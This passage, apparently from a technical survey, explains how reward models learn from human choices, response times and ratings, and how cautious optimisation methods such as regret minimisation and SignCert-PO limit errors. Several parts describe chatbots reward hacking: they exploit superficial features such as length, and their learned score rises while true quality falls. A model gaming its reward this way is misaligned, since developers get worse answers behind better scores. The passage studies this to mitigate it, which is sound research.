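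They prove that the estimate approaches the true utility if all the candidate functions obey a common *Lipschitz bound*, a limit on how fast utility can change between nearby bundles. Under this bound, a candidate that is wrong by Δ about one bundle must also be wrong about the surrounding bundles, so it predicts the wrong winner in a region of comparisons that has a minimum size. Enough random comparisons will fall in that region to reveal the error. Without the bound, the candidate could be right about almost all other bundles, and random comparisons would hardly ever reveal the error.

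That region is small when there are many goods. By the argument in the proof, its size is proportional to Δ^(2d), where d is the number of goods, although the theorem states a better exponent, d. With the proof's exponent and two goods, halving the error would take 256 times as many comparisons.

The theorem also assumes that the probability of picking the better bundle exceeds one half by some fixed margin, however close the two bundles are. This is the jump at indifference discussed earlier, and no smooth choice model has it. The proof can be adapted to smooth models, though this step is not in the paper. Two utility functions that differ by Δ also rank many pairs differently whose true utilities differ by at least three eighths of Δ. Under a smooth model, the person picks the better bundle in those pairs with a probability that exceeds one half by an amount proportional to Δ. The method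 therefore still works, but more slowly, because the exponent rises from 2d to 2d + 1, and halving the error with two goods takes about 1,000 times as many comparisons.

A utility of this kind still only ranks the options, so it doesn't show which gambles the customer would accept. The choices must include gambles to show that. Chambers and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimate of someone's preferences between monetary gambles approaches the truth, so does its estimate of her attitude to risk.

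### Learning the biases too

A known bias does much less harm than an ignored one, so a learner might try to infer both the person's biases and her reward from the same behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

They describe a person as a reward combined with a *planner*, their term for a choice model. Suppose the lunch customer picks soup 73% of the time. She may prefer soup by 1 and follow the Bradley-Terry model. She may prefer the sandwich by 1 and follow a reversed version of the model, which picks the worse option more often. Or she may have no preferences and a planner that picks soup 73% of the time regardless. All three explanations predict the same choices. Observing her at other counters doesn't help, because the reversed planner paired with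 the reversed reward matches the original everywhere. The STARC distance between the first two rewards is 1, the largest possible.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the true one. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols in a computer program, so the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original. The explanation in which the person wants nothing may be simpler than the true one, because real human planning is complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what people want or how they err, and that observing behaviour cannot supply them.

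Kallus's second method has a smaller version of the same ambiguity. It doesn't force the curve to rise, so a falling curve with a reversed reward fits the data equally well. He chooses the sign that makes predicted gaps correlate positively with choices, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they want.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how well a learner can infer rewards with only modest assumptions. They trained a neural network to model how simulated people with various biases plan. In one version, the network first learned from tasks with known rewards. In another, it started as a nearly optimal planner and then adjusted to the person's behaviour. Learning the planner could give more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than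 an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss of accuracy outweighed the gain from learning the bias.

Only this one of the four remedies addresses systematic bias directly, and it works only as far as its extra assumptions are right. It doesn't help with near-indifference or saturation, and it can make both worse, because a more flexible model of the person lets more rewards fit her choices.

### Allowing fewer rewards

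Setting a minimum and a maximum size for the part of the reward that affects the ranking can cure the fragility near indifference and near certainty, as the compactness argument showed. For example, if gaps can't exceed 3, an error of one percentage point moves the inferred gap by about 0.2 at most. Regularisation is a softer version of this remedy. A restriction can also remove a bias. A developer who knows that people don't care about length can prevent the reward from depending on it, although the bias may then shift to features that are common in long answers, such as lists.

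The true reward may lie outside the allowed set. If the limit on a reward gap is 3 and the true gap is 5, the learner estimates 3, which preserves the order of the two options but understates the gap. Restricting the form of the reward can do more harm. Suppose a customer's rewards are 3 for soup with bread, 0 for soup alone, 0 for salad with bread and 1 for salad alone, and she follows the Bradley-Terry model with s = 1. The learner assumes that a meal's reward is the sum of one number for the dish and one for the bread. With unlimited and equally many comparisons of all six pairs, the fitted rewards are 1.31, 0.65, 0.65 and 0, respectively. An assistant using these rewards would order soup on a day without bread, although the customer's true reward is 1 higher for salad.

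A developer could discover this mistake, because the fitted model predicts that she picks soup alone over salad alone 66% of the time, but she does so only 27% of the time. The other comparisons would reveal it even without that one. She picks soup alone over salad with bread half the time, and salad alone over salad with bread 73% of the time, so a model that scores each meal separately would put salad alone above soup alone by 1.

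## Can other kinds of data, or more cautious use of the learned reward, limit the damage?

A developer can record more than a person's choices, such as how long each choice took or how highly the person rates each option. The developer can also decide which options to compare and act more cautiously on the inferred reward. Richer data can make saturation much less harmful, and caution limits the damage from errors whose size the developer can guess. Neither helps much against a bias that affects all the data.

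### What a stopwatch can reveal

In *Time will tell*, the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer first show that no preferences can be inferred from choice frequencies without assumptions about noise. Suppose soup is worth 1 more than the sandwich to the customer on six days out of ten, and 3 less on the other four. She picks soup 60% of the time, but on average the sandwich is worth 0.6 more to her. Any learner that assumes symmetric noise, as the logistic curve does, will infer that she values soup more.

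Lopsided noise like this can arise naturally. In their example, a person chooses between $1 for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of $20, and her attitude to risk varies from day to day (the kind of noise Apesteguia and Ballester recommend for choice models). She takes the gamble only 40% of the time, although its average utility is slightly higher than that of the sure $1.

Response times can help because people usually decide faster when the difference between the options is larger. Psychologists have found this in tasks as different as comparing two numbers and picking a favourite colour. Suppose the customer takes six seconds when the difference is 1 and two seconds when it is 3. All her sandwich choices are then faster than her soup choices, which suggests that she feels more strongly about the sandwich choices.

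The three economists turn this into a rule that compares how many soup and sandwich choices she makes within each time limit. If soup is never behind at any limit, its average reward is at least as high as the sandwich's. The choices made within a given time are those for which that day's gap exceeded some size v in either direction. If soup is never behind, gaps above v are therefore at least as common as gaps below −v, whatever v is. The average gap is the sum of these differences over all values of v, so it can't be negative. This holds however choice time depends on the gap, as long as larger gaps take less time.

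In the example, sandwiches lead by 40 to 0 after two seconds, and soup leads by 60 to 40 after six. Neither leads throughout, so the rule yields no conclusion, which is better than a wrong one. If the noise is symmetric, the rule identifies every preference correctly, given enough data.

Under symmetric noise, response times can also rank two options that the person has never compared. Suppose she picks soup over salad 80% of the time. The gap between them is then below zero on 20% of days and, by symmetry, more than twice its average on another 20%. Those latter days produce the fastest quarter of her soup choices, so the slowest time in that quarter is how long she takes when the gap is exactly twice its average. The learner can find the corresponding time for soup over crackers, using the percentile implied by how often she picks soup over crackers. If the time for salad is longer, the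 average gap between soup and salad is smaller than the one between soup and crackers, so she prefers salad to crackers.

This works even if the amount of noise differs between the pairs, but the link between time and gap must be the same for both pairs. A long or confusing answer could break that link. The 2018 paper proves these results without testing them on people, though it calls the predictions easy to test.

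### Learning rewards from response times

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, assume more about decisions and get a formula for the size of the gap. In their *diffusion model*, evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap, with random jitter on the way, and the person chooses when it reaches one of two barriers. Her choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With a noise scale of 1, the model implies

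gap = 2(2p − 1) · T₀ / T

where p is the share of choices that go to the first option, T is the average decision time for the pair, and T₀ is the average time when the options are equally good. The table assumes that T₀ is 10 seconds and uses their variance formulas to calculate how many comparisons a learner needs for a typical error of 0.1 in the gap.

| True gap | Share choosing the better option | Average time | Comparisons needed, choices only | Comparisons needed, with times |
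|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 9.2 s | 510 | 430 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.6 s | 950 | 530 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3.9 s | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.0 s | 2.2 million | 2,000 |

Between gaps of 5 and 10, the share rises by less than one percentage point, but the average time halves, so times can still distinguish large gaps where choices are saturated. Using times also makes the estimate less sensitive to slips. If the share is one percentage point too low, this formula estimates a true gap of 10 as 9.8, compared with 4.6 earlier.

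However, the learner now depends on accurate timing. If the customer spends one second reading the menu and the learner counts it as decision time, it will estimate the gap as 6.7 instead of 10. In their main analysis, Sawarni and colleagues treat this delay as known.

As with choice frequencies, the learner usually has to pool similar pairs to estimate the average time. The method starts with rough estimates of the gap and the average time, then corrects the gap so that its remaining error depends on the product of the two initial errors. If the estimated time is 10% too high and the rough gap is 20% too low, the corrected gap is about 2% too low. Dividing by the estimated time without this correction would make the gap 9% too low.

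In Sawarni and colleagues' experiments, which included a large set of AI-generated images, this method recovered rewards more accurately than learning from choices alone. But they simulated all the response times with the same diffusion model that the learner assumed, so the experiments show how much response times can help when that model is correct.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used the same diffusion model in a setting where the learner picks its own questions. The learner needed substantially less data with response times and choices than with choices alone. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) covers a wider range of decision models and proves a convergence rate of 1/n for n data points under the diffusion model.

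*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. Because it uses only the order of times within each annotator's comparisons, it needs no formula for time, and it doesn't matter if one annotator is twice as fast as another. In simulations, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to reach the same accuracy.

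It did much less well on real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four annotations for each pair. Reward models trained with these times performed poorly. One likely reason is that the workers also had to grade and justify each choice, so the recorded times included more than the time taken to decide.

The same method worked better when it ranked comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed, raising the score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. But agreement is a rough estimate of how often people choose each option, so this gain came from asking more people the same question. Ranking comparisons by whether annotators called their preference clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

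### What ratings add, and what happens when they are wrong

Ratings give the size of a gap more directly. If an annotator gives one answer 9 out of 10 and another 4, the learner doesn't need to infer a large gap from the rarity of mistakes. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add such ratings to DPO. In the best fit, the reward gap that the trained chatbot implies is

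gap from choices + w · gap in ratings

where w says how far the developer trusts the ratings.

They prove that, with the right w, the bound on the chatbot's shortfall depends on whichever source is more accurate. For choices alone, the bound grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, like the guarantees discussed earlier. Accurate ratings avoid this growth. But more data shrinks only the error from choices. If the raters have a systematic bias, collecting more ratings doesn't reduce their error.

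The right w also depends on how accurate the ratings are, which a developer seldom knows. Viano and colleagues tried five values of w on one chatbot and used the best value for two other chatbots. Their method came first in three of six tests against other training methods, and second or third in the rest.

To test the effect of wrong ratings, they swapped the ratings of the preferred and rejected answers in 10% or 30% of the training data. Performance fell quickly as the number of swaps rose when w was about 4, but the swaps made almost no difference when w was about 1. Suppose choices imply a gap of 1 in favour of answer A, but swapped ratings show a gap of 1 in favour of B. The two gaps cancel out when w is 1, but when w is 4 the chatbot learns that B is better by 3.

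Random swaps are a mild test, because correct ratings of similar answers outweigh them. Raters who always give longer answers an extra point would shift the reward in one direction. Also, as in the dispute about happiness surveys, a step from 4 to 5 may not mean the same as a step from 8 to 9.

A second version of the method treats each rating gap as the true gap plus normally distributed noise. It doesn't need ratings for every pair, and Viano and colleagues found that it still beat ordinary DPO when only half the pairs had them.

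### Measuring a large gap in small steps

A developer who has only choice data can still decide which options people compare. As an earlier example showed, a chain of intermediate lunches can measure a large gap in value more reliably than one direct comparison, but the steps can also be too small. Suppose soup is worth 6 more than plain crackers, and the noise scale is 1. The table shows the total gap the learner infers if every choice share is off by 0.002 (0.2 percentage points).

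| Route | Share choosing the better option at each step | Inferred total, shares 0.002 too low | Inferred total, shares 0.002 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 6 | 99.75% | 5.41 | 7.66 |
| Three steps of 2 | 88.1% | 5.94 | 6.06 |
| Sixty steps of 0.1 | 52.5% | 5.52 | 6.48 |

Each of the sixty small steps has only a tiny error, but together the errors add up to almost 0.5. The best step is about 1.5 units of noise, which is also the gap at which a single comparison was least sensitive to a shift. The exact size hardly matters, since the total is off by less than 0.07 if the better option wins 70% to 90% of the time at every step.

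Adding intermediate steps also reduces the amount of data needed. For the same typical sampling error, three steps of 2 need about a fifth as many comparisons in total as one step of 6.

How the errors combine depends on their cause. With three steps of 2, each shift of 0.002 moves a gap by 0.019. If the shifts are in random directions, the total is typically off by 0.033. If they are all in the same direction, it is off by 0.057. This could happen if annotators slightly favour the first option they see and the better one always comes first. Randomising the order of the options prevents this.

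A bias that works like an extra reward is the same size whether annotators compare two answers directly or through intermediate answers. If annotators act as though every extra hundred words added 0.1 to the reward, an answer that is 300 words longer than another gains 0.3 over it in a direct comparison, and the same 0.3 in total through answers of intermediate length.

A chain does help with inattention. If annotators answer 10% of questions at random and the learner ignores this, it estimates the gap of 6 as 2.9 from direct comparisons and as 5.0 from a chain of three equal steps. Equal steps also make a wrong noise curve less harmful, because the curve distorts every step by the same factor. The steps were unequal in the earlier example, where the logistic curve ranked a sandwich above soup after the learner measured soup's lead over crackers in two steps and the sandwich's in one.

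The developer needs suitable intermediate options and must know roughly where they lie. For a chatbot, these can be, for instance, answers from different stages of its training, and a small first round of comparisons can show which pairs are too uneven. But the chain gives a single scale only if people are about equally careful at every step.

### Acting on the lowest plausible reward

Even good data leave some error in the learned reward. An assistant that picks the option with the highest of many uncertain reward estimates will tend to pick one whose reward is overestimated. Similarly, when a chatbot is trained extensively against a reward model, its learned score often keeps rising while its true quality peaks and then falls.

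*Pessimism* means judging each option by the lowest reward that is still plausible. Suppose the learner estimates that a new curry is worth 3, but anything from 1 to 5 is plausible because the customer has tried it only twice. Soup is worth between 2.3 and 2.7. A pessimistic assistant orders soup, because its lowest plausible value is 2.3 and the curry's is 1. Developers often approximate this with an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained reward models. They use the lowest score in the group, or subtract a penalty when the scores differ.

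The usual KL divergence penalty for moving the chatbot away from its starting point also limits the damage. An error of 5 in a reward gap multiplies the odds between two answers by 1.6 if the penalty's strength τ is 10, and by 148 if τ is 1. The penalty works even if nobody knows where the errors are, but it holds back real improvements just as much.

*Distributionally robust* methods treat every distribution of rewards within some distance of the learned one as plausible, and choose the policy that does best in the worst case. The *Wasserstein distance* used here measures how far the rewards would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

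### Guarding against regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that planning for the lowest plausible reward is too cautious. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the most a policy can fall short of the best policy under the same plausible reward.

Suppose the learned rewards are 3 for soup, 2 for the sandwich and 1 for salad, and they may be wrong by a total of 2 across the three lunches. The paper's formulas give these results.

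| Policy | Soup | Sandwich | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the learned reward | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Maximise the worst-case reward | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minimise the worst-case regret | 75% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The second policy splits its orders so that no single error loses much reward. If soup turns out to be worth 5, this policy gets less reward than it could have, because it orders soup only half the time. The third policy mostly orders soup but sometimes orders the closest competitor. As the possible error grows, it spreads its orders more widely and approaches an equal split.

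A chatbot has too many possible answers to list, so Wang and colleagues approximate the third policy with a bonus. The bonus is larger for answers that score well but that the chatbot seldom gives. The researchers also allow for a larger error as the chatbot moves away from its starting point.

One test of the regret method used a small chatbot with 0.5 billion parameters. The chatbot was trained with one reward model, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. At its peak, the chatbot trained with the regret method had gained 1.43 points of true reward over its starting point. GRPO, the same standard training without the regret method's bonus, gained 1.27. An ensemble with a penalty for disagreement gained 1.00, and maximising the worst-case reward gained 0.79.

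The advantage over standard training depended on the details of the method. A simpler version, which gave the whole bonus to one answer in each group, gained only 1.17. The researchers also used the stand-in for the true reward to set the size of the allowed error and tune other settings. In practice, a developer would need new human judgements to do this.

They prove that if the learned reward ranks all answers correctly and only the sizes of the gaps are wrong, minimising regret achieves at least as much true reward as maximising the worst case. But with the right ranking, the best policy is to give the top answer every time, so the theorem shows only which form of caution loses less true reward when no caution is needed.

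### Discounting signs that are easy to flip

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) look for the individual scores that a developer should trust least. In GRPO and similar methods, the chatbot writes several answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. The difference is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An advantage with the wrong sign therefore makes a worse-than-average answer more likely, or a better-than-average answer less likely.

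The researchers ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip each sign. They consider changes only to its last layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the answer's features. The smallest change that flips the sign is then

radius = size of the advantage / distance of the answer's features from the group's average

The SignCert-PO method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the change it is meant to guard against. Suppose two answers are both at a distance of 1 from the average, with advantages of 2 and 0.2, and ε is 0.4. The first advantage falls to 1.6. The second becomes −0.2, so training now makes that answer slightly less likely.

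The tests covered summarizing online posts (TL;DR) and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm). A stronger AI model again stood in for the true reward. The table shows how often that model rated the chatbot's answers above human-written ones.

| Task and chatbot | Before training | Standard training | Best of three other cautious methods | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
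| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, standard training made both chatbots worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. SignCert-PO performed best in five of the six settings, and its advantage was largest with the smallest chatbot, whose reward model was also small. The researchers tuned every method using the stand-in for the true reward, so these results are probably better than a developer would get without that stand-in.

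SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty, which limits how far training can move the chatbot from its starting model. When Ono and colleagues cut the penalty to a tenth of its usual strength, the true reward collapsed with both SignCert-PO and standard training.

### When every plausible reward has the wrong order

Both experiments used an AI model in place of a human annotator. They therefore test errors that occur because a reward model is small or has too little data, but they provide little evidence about biases that real annotators share.

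In the earlier example of a short, accurate answer and a long, vague one, a habit of favouring length lowered the short answer's share of choices from 60% to 45%. The true reward gap is 0.41 in favour of the short answer. After 10,000 comparisons, a Bradley-Terry learner estimates a gap of 0.20 in favour of the long one, with a 95% range from 0.16 to 0.24. More data would narrow this range around the wrong value. Because every value in the range favours the long answer, a pessimistic learner picks it, and so does one that minimises worst-case regret.

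Ensembles have the same weakness, because models trained on the same comparisons learn the same bias. Ono and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that chatbots still exploit superficial features when every model in an ensemble rewards them. The radius in SignCert-PO doesn't reveal the problem, since a reward model can be firmly wrong. Response times and ratings from the same annotators don't reveal it either, because annotators who like length will probably choose long answers faster and rate them higher.

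If the order is reversed, the ranking of the cautious methods can reverse too. Suppose the true rewards in the lunch example are 1 for soup, 2 for the sandwich and 3 for salad. Always ordering soup earns 1, minimising worst-case regret earns 1.25, maximising the worst-case reward earns 1.5, and an equal split earns 2. More caution about the learned reward can't make either robust method favour salad, because at most it spreads the orders evenly.

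Limiting how far training can move the chatbot from its original behavior still reduces the harm. A larger τ means a tighter limit. If the chatbot originally gave the long and short answers equally often, training on the wrong reward gap of 0.20 raises the long answer's share to 55% when τ is 1, and to 88% when τ is 0.1.

The developer can also widen the plausible range to allow for a biased choice model, but has to guess by how much. Suppose the developer allows for an error of 15 percentage points in either direction. The unbiased share for the short answer could then be anywhere from 30% to 60%, which just includes the true share. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret still gives the long answer 68% of the time.
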